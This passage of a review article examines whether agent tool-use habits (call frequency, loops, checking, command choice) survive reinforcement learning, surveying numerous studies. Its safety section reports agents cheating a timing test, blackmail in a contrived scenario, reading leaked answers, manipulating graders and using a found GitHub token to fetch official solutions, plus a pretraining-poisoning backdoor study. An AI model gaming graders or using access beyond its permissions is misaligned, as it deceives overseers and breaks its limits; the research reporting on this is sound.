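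Yue, Chen and colleagues made a related argument about ability in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). According to Qu's summary of their results in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each gets one attempt at a problem, but with enough attempts the base models often catch up. This suggests that the base models could already produce the successful solutions and that training mostly made those solutions more likely.

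Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forward from the starting value or backward from the result. Each method suited one of two types of puzzle, but the SFT examples used a method chosen at random, regardless of the type.

Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles then raised this model's accuracy to at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited each puzzle. Models that had seen only forward solutions plateaued at about 60%, and those that had seen only backward solutions at about 50%. The mixed model also got better at carrying out each method, which contributed less to the gain. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods.

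### The case that reward builds new strategies

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue that reward can also combine weak parts into a strategy that the base model almost never produces. They pretrained a small model on rules for lengthening and shortening strings of letters one step at a time, then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right single letter. Many problems were too long to finish one step at a time within the model's output limit.

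During reinforcement learning, the model learned to combine steps. For example, two of the rules turn `ae` into `c` and `bc` into `a`. The trained model could rewrite `bae` directly as `a` instead of applying the two rules in turn. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

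This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning does more than choose among complete solutions that the base model can already reach in practice. The base model may still have had a small chance of producing the solutions found after training, because zero successes in 32,768 attempts is compatible with an average success rate of about one in 11,000. The training problems also included easier ones, so the model could learn a shortcut on problems it sometimes solved and then use it on harder ones.

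The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B when it was trained to simplify logic circuits. SFT taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time. On four levels of circuits too long for that method, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

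Models learned more shortcuts when their pretraining data contained many shortening steps in a row. When Abdulsalam and colleagues made long runs of these steps less common but kept their overall share the same, the shortcuts mostly did not appear.

They also compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its successful attempts. GRPO reinforces a step in proportion to the share of successes that contain it minus the share of failures that contain it. In the earlier example with five attempts, both successes ran the tests and so did one of the three failures, so the difference is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. GRPO still makes a harmful step less likely when it occurs in a few successes but is more common in failures. Rejection fine-tuning copies such steps along with the rest of the successful attempt, and in the experiment it left the model with many more invalid shortcuts.

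The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. A shortcut counts as new if the test is whether the base model could solve the whole problem in practice. But its parts were in the pretraining data, and some attempts must have combined them before reward could reinforce the result. Qu makes a similar distinction. If a model already produces complete solutions, reward can make them more common. If it can do each part but rarely combines them, it has to learn the combination. If it lacks some parts, it probably needs more examples first.

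In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some models that reliably carried out each part of a task didn't improve through reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. Given a modest number of worked examples that combined the parts, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

A new skill can also spread to situations where the model never tried it. In one run of the key-and-hammer game, a model never used the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching tools on that type rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from other obstacles to switch tools after a failure. A skill therefore has to succeed somewhere during reinforcement learning, but not in every situation where the model will later use it.

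### What carries over to tool use

GRPO compares attempts the same way on agent tasks as on mathematics and toy tasks, although those leave out much of an agent's work. Reward should therefore be able to make occasional use of `pytest` regular, and to combine searching, editing and testing into a routine that the base model rarely completes. The pretraining result from the string task suggests that sessions showing these steps in sequence would help more than the same commands scattered across tutorials. That would fit the gains from trajectories in mid-training, though nobody has tested this explanation on agents.

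Unlike the models in the toy tasks, an agent has a prompt that lists the available tools. It may try an unfamiliar tool because of its description, and a developer can add an instruction to make that more likely. A habit that never appears under one prompt could therefore be present at the start of training under another.

The arithmetic puzzles show why an average prevalence can mislead. With equal numbers of the two types of puzzle, the model worked forward about half the time both before and after training. But it chose at random before training and nearly always chose correctly afterwards. An agent that uses `grep` in half of its searches before and after training could have changed just as much, by learning when semantic search works better. To detect such a change, researchers would have to measure prevalence separately for each kind of task.

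Habits that don't affect the reward may still change during reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model only on TinyGSM, it mixed single and double quotation marks in its programs' descriptions. Reinforcement learning made it settle on one kind, although the choice has no effect on the answer. That kind may have spread by chance or because it happened to occur in better solutions. An agent's preference between two equivalent commands could shift in the same way.

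Small advantages are also hard to measure in long agent sessions, where dozens of choices lead to a single reward. If a researcher scores 36 groups of 16 attempts and half the attempts contain the habit, the standard error of *g* is about 0.08, so an advantage of 0.05 could not be distinguished from zero. An advantage of that size could still make the habit much more common over a long training run.

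## Experiments that vary the starting habit and keep reinforcement learning fixed

If the convergence objection is right, copies of one model that start with different tool-use habits will behave alike after the same reinforcement learning. The reward alone can't explain any difference that remains, because it was the same for every copy.

These experiments give the strongest kind of evidence on which habits survive reinforcement learning. But the copies may also differ in how well they learned to use the tool, and a difference at the end of a short run might have disappeared in a longer one.

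Two studies from 2026 ran this experiment on tool calling, and their results seem to conflict. In one, models that initially made many calls kept making them. In the other, the model that initially made the most calls almost stopped using tools.

### Five starts for a maths model

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ASTER*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on competition maths problems. Its one tool was a Python interpreter that keeps its variables between calls. Training used GRPO, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model and up to 50 calls per attempt. The researchers compared five starting conditions:

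| Start | Cold-start data | Tool calls during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | Stayed minimal |
| ZeroForceTool | None, but a correct answer earned reward only if the attempt used a tool | Rose, then often fell back to shallow checks |
| ReTool | Text solutions with the calculations rewritten as code | Rose, then dropped to a low level |
| DemyAgent | Complete trajectories by a coding model | Reached about 4 per attempt |
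| ASTER | 45,000 complete trajectories by GPT-OSS-20B | Stayed high |

The ASTER start also gave the best accuracy. The ReTool and DemyAgent starts did no better than Zero, so a cold start doesn't necessarily help.

Zero's result isn't surprising, because the tool-use habit barely existed at the start. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model a Python tool before any tool training, and it averaged 0.07 calls per attempt. Image models behave similarly. *Deep But Reliable* (2025) reports that without a cold start they gave short answers after very few turns, which fits the decline in tool calls in *ImagineAgent*.

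ZeroForceTool is the only condition with a different reward, one that requires tool use. A model can meet that requirement by solving the problem without the tool and then running a trivial check with it, and the trained model often did roughly that. So rewarding tool use directly doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use the tool to solve problems.

The comparison between the three cold starts is less controlled because the datasets differ in more than the number of calls. Most ReTool and DemyAgent trajectories contain only one or two calls, but they also come from different teachers than ASTER's, and DemyAgent's dataset is far smaller, with about 3,000 trajectories. The choice of teacher can greatly change how often a model calls tools. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 16,000 trajectories from GPT-OSS-120B, it made 29.3 calls per attempt, compared with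 1.2 when they used the same number of trajectories from MiniMax-M2.7.

### Sparse and dense subsets of the same data

Zhang and colleagues dealt with the teacher problem by splitting their own 45,000 trajectories by number of calls. They gave separate copies of the model a cold start on each subset, followed by the same reinforcement learning. From best to worst, the final accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, was:

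1. at least 9 calls (4,000 trajectories)
2. the full dataset (45,000)
3. at most 5 calls (37,000)
4. at most 1 call (22,000)

During reinforcement learning, each model's pattern of tool calls stayed close to that in its cold-start data. This is the best evidence so far that a copied calling habit can survive this training. The amount of data can't explain which models were more accurate, because the model trained on the smallest subset was the most accurate.

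Problem difficulty might explain some of it. Teachers probably make more calls on harder problems, so the dense subset may also be the hardest. The researchers checked that the ReTool and ASTER datasets were about equally difficult (around 90% of the problems in each were easy for the model), but that check doesn't cover the subsets.

Zhang and colleagues think the dense start works because it keeps the model exploring. The model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, stayed higher throughout training.

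Some of the surviving calls were not useful. On one AIME problem, the finished ASTER model had computed the correct sum by turn 15 but kept checking it until turn 48, partly because of a bug in its check. It still did better than the model with the ReTool start, which wrote one long program, got an error and gave a wrong answer on its second turn.

The number of calls per attempt also changed during reinforcement learning. In the main run, which used the dense subset, it fell during the first stage and rose again when the researchers raised the length limit from about 18,000 to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 72.7% for the original model without tools to 54.6% after the cold start, so a developer who judged the cold start by its immediate effect on accuracy would have rejected it. After reinforcement learning, accuracy reached 85.0%.

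### Three depths for an image model

Hu and colleagues, whose theorem the previous section covers, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can process images, two tools: Zoom, which enlarges part of the image, and Code, which runs Python but has no access to the image. They built three SFT datasets of 2,000 trajectories each. In each dataset, 750 trajectories used Zoom, 750 used Code, and 500, the same in all three, used no tool. The tool-using trajectories had one call each in the Low dataset, two or three in Medium, and at least four in High.

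All three models then went through 32 updates of GRPO on the same questions in the same order, with reward only for a correct final answer. Each attempt could include up to eight calls. The table shows results on 6,431 test questions before and after reinforcement learning.

| Start | Attempts that use a tool | Calls per tool-using attempt | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy with tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
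| Low | 67.7% → 75.0% | 1.21 → 1.32 | 59.3% → 67.7% | 59.7% → 67.7% |
| Medium | 58.5% → 20.8% | 3.98 → 3.03 | 47.4% → 67.7% | 62.1% → 70.6% |
| High | 50.6% → 5.4% | 5.59 → 6.32 | 43.5% → 66.2% | 63.5% → 68.9% |

The three models were trained with the same reward and reached similar accuracy, but one used tools in three quarters of its attempts and another in about one in twenty.

The changes are in the direction the theorem predicts. Before reinforcement learning, the High model scored 20 points lower with tools than without them, and the Medium model 15 points lower, so both could earn more reward by answering directly. Tools made almost no difference to the Low model's score, and its habit lasted.

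The Low model kept its habit of using tools in most attempts, even though it was equally accurate without them on average. The effect of tools varied by task. After training, they raised its accuracy by 4.8 points on questions about scientific charts and lowered it by 3.4 points on a visual maths benchmark.

Each model's habit of making many or few calls when it used a tool also partly survived. The High model still made the most calls and the Low model the fewest, and this order held throughout training. Within the training batches, however, the High model's figure fell from about four calls to between 2.3 and 3.5.

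### Does deep tool use survive?

In both studies, models that had copied long sequences of calls still made more calls than the others when they used a tool. The studies disagree about whether these models keep choosing to use a tool at all. Zhang and colleagues mostly report the average number of calls, while Hu and colleagues report separately whether a model uses a tool and how many calls it then makes.

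**Text or images.** A calculation can be very hard to do without code, but a model can often answer a question about an image without zooming in. In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same image model and found that it learned to skip its visual tools when it was rewarded only for correct answers. The model was still bad at using the tools, and many questions didn't require them. The researchers prevented this by adding a bonus for using the tools on questions where the model rarely used them.

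The same pattern appears in video tasks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ParaVT* that tool calls fell to almost zero within seven steps of reinforcement learning when the model could often answer from the initial frames alone. Their fix included varying the number of frames so that some questions were hard to answer without the tool.

But images alone can't explain the disagreement, because the Low model used tools more after training on the same questions. The High model's use of Code also fell, from 32.7% of attempts to 6.3%, though its use of Zoom fell further, from 30.6% to 1.7%. Whether tools help with a task seems to matter more than whether the task involves images.

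**Length of reinforcement learning.** A difference in training length doesn't explain the results. When Hu and colleagues doubled the High model's run to 64 updates, tool use didn't recover but fell to 0.12%. At that rate, only about three of the 2,560 attempts in each update would contain a call, which leaves almost nothing to reinforce. ASTER's main run was much longer, with several passes through 17,000 problems in the first stage alone, and its model still used tools heavily at the end.

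**Amount of SFT.** The High model may not have learned to use tools well enough. It was trained on 2,000 trajectories for one epoch (one pass through the SFT data), while the dense ASTER model was trained on 4,000 for six. Cheng and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. Training was stable only from epoch 8. After one epoch, the model called tools often but badly, which seems similar to the High model's behavior. After 16, it had apparently started to copy the teacher's quirks.

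**Token budgets and reasoning before each call.** Hu and colleagues kept the length of trajectories roughly equal across their datasets, so more calls left less room for reasoning before each one. That reasoning averaged 623 tokens in Low, 302 in Medium and 161 in High. Zhang and colleagues didn't match lengths, and their SFT allowed up to 32,000 tokens per trajectory, so a trajectory with many calls could also contain plenty of reasoning. This difference would reconcile the two studies, and Hu and colleagues give a similar explanation, but *ASTER* doesn't report how much reasoning came before each call.

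Descriptions of the data can't replace that measurement. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the DemyAgent data and lists analysis before each tool call among its strengths. Zhang and colleagues describe trajectories from coding teachers like DemyAgent's as short and reactive. After SFT alone, a related Qwen3-4B model scored 29.8% on AIME 2025 with the DemyAgent data and 3.7% with the ReTool data. In the ASTER experiments, however, neither start beat Zero after reinforcement learning.

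Yu, Yang and colleagues also argue that a few deliberate calls work better than many, which is nearly the opposite of ASTER's conclusion. But their reward includes a bonus for each call, up to a limit, so their results don't show which calling habits would last through outcome-only training.

**Examples without tools.** The share of direct answers in the training data may also explain the results, but neither study tests this. Direct answers made up a quarter of each of Hu and colleagues' datasets, and the High model began reinforcement learning by answering directly about half the time. GRPO could therefore compare attempts with and without tools, and the ones without tools did better. ASTER's dense subset had no direct answers. If nearly every attempt uses the tool, GRPO has few attempts without it to compare, as with the shared opening `ls`. Adding direct answers to ASTER's dense subset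 would test this explanation.

Some of the missing calls may also have been attempted but malformed. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes models that began to confuse the markers around a tool call, until they opened a call and immediately ended their turn, even though they still had some ability to use the tool. Hu and colleagues count only calls that run, so a formatting failure would look like a lost habit in their data. Formatting failures probably aren't the main cause, since the High model became much more accurate as its calls disappeared.

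### Keeping the trajectories with the most reasoning

Hu and colleagues tested their explanation by filtering the High dataset. They ranked its tool-using trajectories by average reasoning per call and kept the top ones, along with a proportional share of direct answers. LF25 has 320 of the 2,000 trajectories and about 25% of the training tokens. LF50 has 720 trajectories and about 50%. They repeated the filtered datasets during SFT so that each model trained on about the same number of tokens, and then used the same reinforcement learning.

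| SFT data | Final accuracy with tools |
|---|---|
| Full High dataset | 66.2% |
| LF50 | 67.9% |
| LF25 | 69.8% |
| Random selection, same size as LF25 | 66.7% |
| Random selection, also matched for source, tool, number of calls and length | 68.4% |
| Longest total reasoning | 65.2% |
| LF50 with about half the reasoning before each call deleted | 65.9% |

LF25's advantage over the full dataset looks real. Over three training runs each, LF25 averaged 69.6% and the full dataset 67.5%. LF25 also did better with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B.

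It is less certain that reasoning before the call caused the improvement. LF25 beat the matched random selection by only 1.4 points, and separate runs on the full dataset had a standard deviation of 1.1. Deleting reasoning from the same trajectories, a more direct test, lowered accuracy by 2 points. But the model with shortened reasoning was also trained on everything else in those trajectories twice as often, which may have lowered its accuracy.

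The model seems to have learned to use tools better from LF25. After reinforcement learning, the LF25 model used Code's results correctly in 71.3% of cases on one maths benchmark, compared with 41.9% for the High model, as judged by GPT-6.1-Sol. On another, the figures were 84.2% and 58.5%. Access to tools raised the LF25 model's accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered the High model's by 2.7.

Tool calls may not fully explain those last two figures, because both models used tools on only a few percent of the questions. Just listing a tool in the prompt can affect accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-Thinking dropped from 66.0% to 58.0% on a maths benchmark when it had a Python tool available, even though it made almost no calls.

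The filter didn't preserve the habit of using tools in the main experiment. Over 32 updates, tool use fell from 57.2% to 5.6% of attempts with LF25 and from 62.3% to 8.0% with the full dataset. The longer run is more encouraging:

| Update | Tool use, full High dataset | Tool use, LF25 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.8% | 58.5% |
| 8 | 12.3% | 36.0% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| 32 | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| 48 | 0.2% | 8.8% |
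| 64 | 0.1% | 19.1% |

With LF25, the habit nearly disappeared and then partly recovered, perhaps because the few remaining calls had become worth making. We'd expect this if better reasoning helps tool use survive, but the result comes from one long run of each model. The habit's survival may therefore depend on reasoning before each call, though there is better evidence that such reasoning improves accuracy than that it preserves the habit.

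### Choosing a tool or a command

Both studies measure how often and how deeply a model uses tools, but not whether an agent that prefers `grep` to `find`, or short search queries to long ones, keeps that preference after reinforcement learning. ASTER's models had only a Python interpreter, so they couldn't show a preference between tools.

The closest result is the High model's choice between Zoom and Code. It used the two about equally often before reinforcement learning, and used Code almost four times as often as Zoom afterwards. So reward can change the balance between two tools even while the use of both is falling. But Zoom and Code do different jobs, unlike `grep` and a similar search command, so the model may have shifted toward Code because it was more useful.

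The habits in these experiments also came from teacher models through SFT, not from people's text in pretraining. Yandex's comparison of base models trained with and without agentic data could have helped here, but *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* doesn't report how the two models used tools.

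## Which habits last in fully trained agents

The experiments in the last section used small models trained to use one or two tools. Full-scale agents go through more training stages and pick up many habits at once. A few developers have counted their models' behaviors at successive checkpoints. These counts show at which stage a habit appeared or disappeared, but they are weaker evidence of why, because each stage changes several things at once.

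### Interrupting and waiting in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models and follows the largest, with 375 billion parameters, through its later training:

1. Mid-training on about 1.9 trillion tokens, with agent trajectories included from the start.
2. Reinforcement learning of five separate experts, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions and abstaining.
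3. A merge of the five experts into one model by combining their weights.
4. SFT on about 330 billion tokens.

Because SFT comes last, imitation can overwrite whatever reward has taught the model.

The team tested the checkpoints on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a harness called Terminus-2, which gives the agent one continuous terminal session. If the agent starts a three-minute build and the screen hasn't changed after ten seconds, it can wait and look again or press Ctrl+C and try something else. The team counted an interrupt loop whenever five or more turns in a row each contained an interrupt, exit or kill command.

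| Measure | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning and merging | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
| Attempts with an interrupt loop | 12.9% | 11.6% | Under 1% |
| Badly formatted replies per attempt | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the agent got into loops, but it almost eliminated exact repetition of commands within them. The share of consecutive turns in loops that repeated exactly the same commands fell from 61.8% after mid-training to 0.3% after reinforcement learning. The agent's reasoning also became less repetitive. In 57 attempts by the mid-trained model, whole blocks of reasoning recurred word for word, up to 76 times in a row. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning was no more repetitive inside loops than outside them, though the agent was still interrupting. Supervised fine-tuning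 (SFT) then removed almost all of the loops.

The released model waits by default when the terminal stalls, and it may have learned this from the Terminus-2 sessions used for SFT. In those sessions, the agent waited in 70.1% of the turns where the screen had not changed. In the terminal sessions that the team examined from the last part of mid-training, the agent waited in none of the 446 such turns. We predicted in earlier sections that tutorials and screen recordings would teach a model little about waiting, and these mid-training sessions had the same gap. Training a second copy of the model without the SFT sessions would show whether they caused the habit.

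The team also reports that waiting first emerged during reinforcement learning, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Less than 5% of the mid-trained agent's repeated commands were waits, compared with about half after reinforcement learning and nearly all in the released model. However, reinforcement learning also made repeated commands rare, so the share that were waits could have risen even if the agent waited no more often. For example, if 4 of an agent's 100 repeats are waits and training removes all but 4 of the other 96, then half of the remaining repeats are waits. Settling this would require knowing how often each checkpoint waited after the screen stayed unchanged.

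If the agent did wait more during reinforcement learning, it didn't copy the habit from Terminus-2 sessions, because neither mid-training nor reinforcement learning included any. It could have learned to wait from reward in another environment, since waiting may let a slow command finish and help solve the task.

SFT didn't stop repetitive loops in every model in the family. The K2 Team found that training on long agent sessions made its small models prone to looping. After SFT, it gave the models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters a short round of preference tuning, using pairs built from the models' own looping output. Looping may therefore be a sign of a weak model as well as of missing examples.

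### Formatting and checking

Terminus-2 rejects any reply it can't parse, and the table shows that these rejections more than doubled during reinforcement learning, even as the agent got better at the tasks. The team attributes the increase to reinforcement learning not rewarding this harness's format. SFT on sessions in that format then nearly eliminated the rejections. An agent's skill with a format therefore seems to depend on which harness it last trained in, and can decline while its general ability improves.

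Other developers fix the format before reinforcement learning. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main failing was badly formatted commands. They fine-tuned it on 6,548 of its own successful trajectories, leaving out the turns that had caused formatting errors. That raised the score to about 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. There was no separate teacher, so the fine-tuning mostly made the model's better attempts more typical.

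K2-Horizon's largest model also came to check its work less. Between the end of mid-training and release, the share of turns spent on checks, such as running `pytest` or comparing files with `diff`, fell from 17.4% to 11.7%, and the average attempt shrank from 43.6 turns to 24.9. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of 7.6 checks per attempt before and 2.9 after. The share of file operations that were reads rather than writes rose from 42% to 55% over the same period.

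Two stronger agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, passed 80.4% and 78.2% of the tasks. They spent 10.4% and 11.8% of their turns on checks and needed only about 11 turns per attempt. K2-Horizon's movement towards these figures fits the convergence objection, since an agent that gets things right sooner has less to check. But K2-Horizon could also have copied the change from the final SFT sessions, which may have contained fewer checks.

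### One starting model, two opposite changes

In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared an agent before and after reinforcement learning, with no SFT afterward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on coding trajectories from a GLM-4.7 teacher, then trained it with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. The reward was 1 if all the tests gave the expected result, and there was no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training tasks, called pymethods2test, each require a single Python function and involve no repository to explore.

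The researchers then ran both versions three times on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified:

| Average per attempt | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the conversation | 40.5 | 53.3 |
| Tokens in the conversation | 18,432 | 23,686 |
| Messages by the agent | 20.0 | 26.3 |
| Tokens written by the agent | 4,254 | 6,499 |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 |
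| Share of tool responses that were errors | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| Tokens of marked-off thinking | 30.3 | 65.4 |
| Self-correcting phrases | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Share of calls that declare the task complete | 1.9% | 3.0% |

After training, the agent did more of nearly everything, including making mistakes. Of the 100 tasks, it solved 18 that it had failed before and failed one that it had solved. Multiplying the last row by the number of calls shows that the agent declared a task complete about 0.6 times per attempt before training and 1.2 times after, so many of the earlier attempts must have ended without any such declaration. Raoof and colleagues report that reinforcement learning turned many attempts that used to run out of time into completed ones.

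The average increase doesn't hold for every task. The researchers had GPT-5 compare 30 pairs of attempts, each with one attempt at a task before training and one at the same task after. In 8 pairs, GPT-5 judged that the trained agent had made fewer calls or worked more briefly. The agent may have learned to be quicker on some types of task, but its attempts at the same task also vary in length from run to run, so one pair per task isn't enough to distinguish learning from chance.

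The paper's main text says the trained agent works compactly, with less exploratory use of `sed` and `grep`. That is hard to reconcile with a 31% rise in tool calls. The table also counts every shell command as the same tool, so it can't show whether the agent used those two commands less.

Reinforcement learning didn't always cause this increase either. When Raoof and colleagues trained the same starting model in the same way on a set of freelance-style tasks, it took 11% fewer turns, made 8% fewer tool calls, wrote 42% less thinking and corrected itself 59% less often than before training. On one finance task, it went from 55 tool calls over 113 turns to 6 calls over 12 turns.

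This is good evidence that the tasks used in reinforcement learning affect how much an agent works. But the two comparisons almost certainly used different test tasks, because the starting model corrected itself 0.63 times per attempt in the first and 19.7 times in the second. The first agent might also have looked briefer if the researchers had tested it on finance tasks. Running all three versions of the model on both sets of tasks would show how much of the difference came from training.

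The result also depends on when training stops. In the run on Python functions, average reward peaked at about 0.51 and then fell to about 0.14. By the end, the agent was thinking at length, making fewer tool calls and running out of time in about 80% of attempts. The researchers kept a checkpoint from before this collapse, and a later one would have shown reinforcement learning reducing tool use.

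The agent needed some starting habit for reinforcement learning to work. Reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen3-8B, without first training it on the teacher's trajectories, produced an agent that solved 1.0% of the issues, compared with 35.7% for the agent trained in both stages.

### From base model to finished agent

Qin and colleagues compared the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 with the fully trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. A comparison that starts from a base model covers more of the training than one that starts from a later checkpoint.

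| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B, base → finished | MiMo-V2.5, base → finished |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 34.2% → 49.4% | 37.7% → 74.0% |
| Made a valid edit to source code | 70.0% → 79.4% | 62.1% → 96.3% |
| Actively tested | 85.9% → 96.8% | 76.8% → 99.8% |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 31.8% → 63.8% | 28.3% → 57.3% |
| Explicitly submitted the work | 20.6% → 52.2% | 26.8% → 89.0% |
| Ended with an empty patch | 22.6% → 13.0% | 34.7% → 1.6% |
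| Changed exactly the same files as the official fix | 44.9% → 61.1% | 57.4% → 72.1% |

Testing was already common in both base models and became nearly universal after training. Their responses to failed tests changed much more, with both models becoming about twice as likely to revise their code. This fits the earlier point that code repositories rarely record how people recover from failed attempts, so base models should have had more left to learn about recovering from failures than about testing.

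However, the two sets of figures come from different harnesses. The base models ran in ASAP, which provides example steps and hints and limits each attempt to 30 steps, while the finished models ran in ordinary SWE-agent. Some of the finished models' extra testing and revising could come from SWE-agent's prompt, which encourages testing. Some of the base models' missing submissions could come from attempts that reached the step limit before submitting.

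This problem has less effect on comparisons between the two models within each column. Qwen's base model edited more often than MiMo's, but after post-training the order reversed, and MiMo also had far fewer empty patches. The two models' starting styles therefore didn't last, and a developer couldn't have used the base models' editing rates to predict which finished agent would edit more often.

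K2-Horizon's decline in checking is compatible with the rise in testing here. Qin and colleagues measure the share of attempts that include any active testing, while the K2 Team measures the share of turns spent on checks. If an agent went from running ten tests in half of its attempts to running one test in every attempt, the first share would rise and the second would probably fall.

### Safety-related behaviour

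Reinforcement learning greatly changed how common some of Beam's behaviours were, but Gemini appears to be a counterexample. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that were given only Gemini's SFT with the production models, which had also been through the rest of post-training.

The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly across the evaluations. These covered refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, choices in ethical dilemmas, and signs that a model had detected that it was being tested. The researchers also compared the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. They hadn't expected such a close match and caution against applying the finding to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

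In one tool-use evaluation, the model works in Gemini CLI and has to speed up an algorithm, while a script it can't edit measures the time. A second model judges how often it cheats. The SFT-only models already cheated at about the same rate as the production models, so this habit didn't need Gemini's reinforcement learning. One might have expected reinforcement learning to create it, because cheating can earn reward without solving the task.

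That doesn't show that the habit was copied from people, because the SFT examples could include responses by earlier models that had learned from reward, as Beam's did. Reward might also still be able to change these behaviours, despite the match. Many of Gemini's training tasks may give the same reward whether or not a model is cautious about harmful requests, in which case the growth equation predicts little change. Reflection AI, by contrast, studied cases where its reward did favour the behaviour. The two findings are compatible if Gemini's reinforcement learning mostly neither favoured nor penalised the behaviours Google measured, but nobody has published the selective advantages that would confirm this.

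Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing the SFT examples that display a behaviour often works surprisingly poorly as a way to reduce it. The follow-up examines three traits of SFT-only Gemini that other models lack, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Filtering may fail because the remaining examples carry the same trait less visibly, or because pretraining contributes more to the trait than SFT does. Either way, knowing the stage at which a behaviour appears does not identify the examples responsible for it.

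Preference tuning can partly undo what SFT has taught. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the values that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expresses at different stages of its post-training. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during preference tuning. The researchers could also predict how values would change in preference tuning from the dataset, without training the model, with a rank correlation of 0.741. This is evidence that the data determines the direction of the change. However, the study measured expressed values, and its results may not apply to tool-use habits.

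The K2 Team had GPT-5.6 Sol review the released K2-Horizon model's 500 successful attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and it flagged 24 (4.8%) for exploiting something in the environment. In eight, the agent read an expected answer left in the task's setup files, and in two it manipulated the grader. In one case, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then found a GitHub access token on the machine, tracked down the benchmark's public repository and downloaded material from the official solution. The team didn't run this audit on earlier checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the habit came from copying or from reward.

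In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted an association between a situation and a specific command during pretraining. The association persisted through clean SFT, preference tuning and GRPO in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

### The evidence habit by habit

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. Its last column grades the strongest evidence that each habit was copied, from the pattern only appearing in the training data (weakest) to experiments that change the data (strongest). No study covered here follows git workflow, web search or insecure configuration settings through the stages of one agent's training, so those cells are marked "unknown".

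| Habit | Likely source | Observed fate | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command choice | Teacher trajectories, with web text supplying the commands | A planted association lasted in small models. Use of `sed -n` jumped between two releases of Claude Opus. | Changed data for the planted association; otherwise a pattern in the data, from one student and its teacher |
| Git workflow | Unknown (agents' long commit messages don't match people's) | Unknown | Unknown |
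| Web search | Human demonstrations in WebGPT; teacher trajectories in newer agents | Unknown | Pattern in the data |
| Code search | Shell commands in web text and teacher trajectories, limited by the tools in the harness | Unknown | Pattern in the data |
| Call frequency | Cold-start trajectories | Lasted in maths models and in an image model for which tools did no harm. Nearly vanished where direct answers did better. Rose or fell with the tasks used in reinforcement learning. | Changed data |
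| Loops | Too few examples of waiting and recovery, and weak models | Lasted through reinforcement learning in K2-Horizon's largest model, then almost vanished in SFT. Two smaller versions needed extra training. | Changed data, in student models, though the amount of data also differed |
| Insecure shortcuts | Public code and question-and-answer sites, unproven | Insecure database queries became much more common under a reward for passing tests. Unknown for configuration settings. | Base models already write vulnerable code; unknown for configuration settings |
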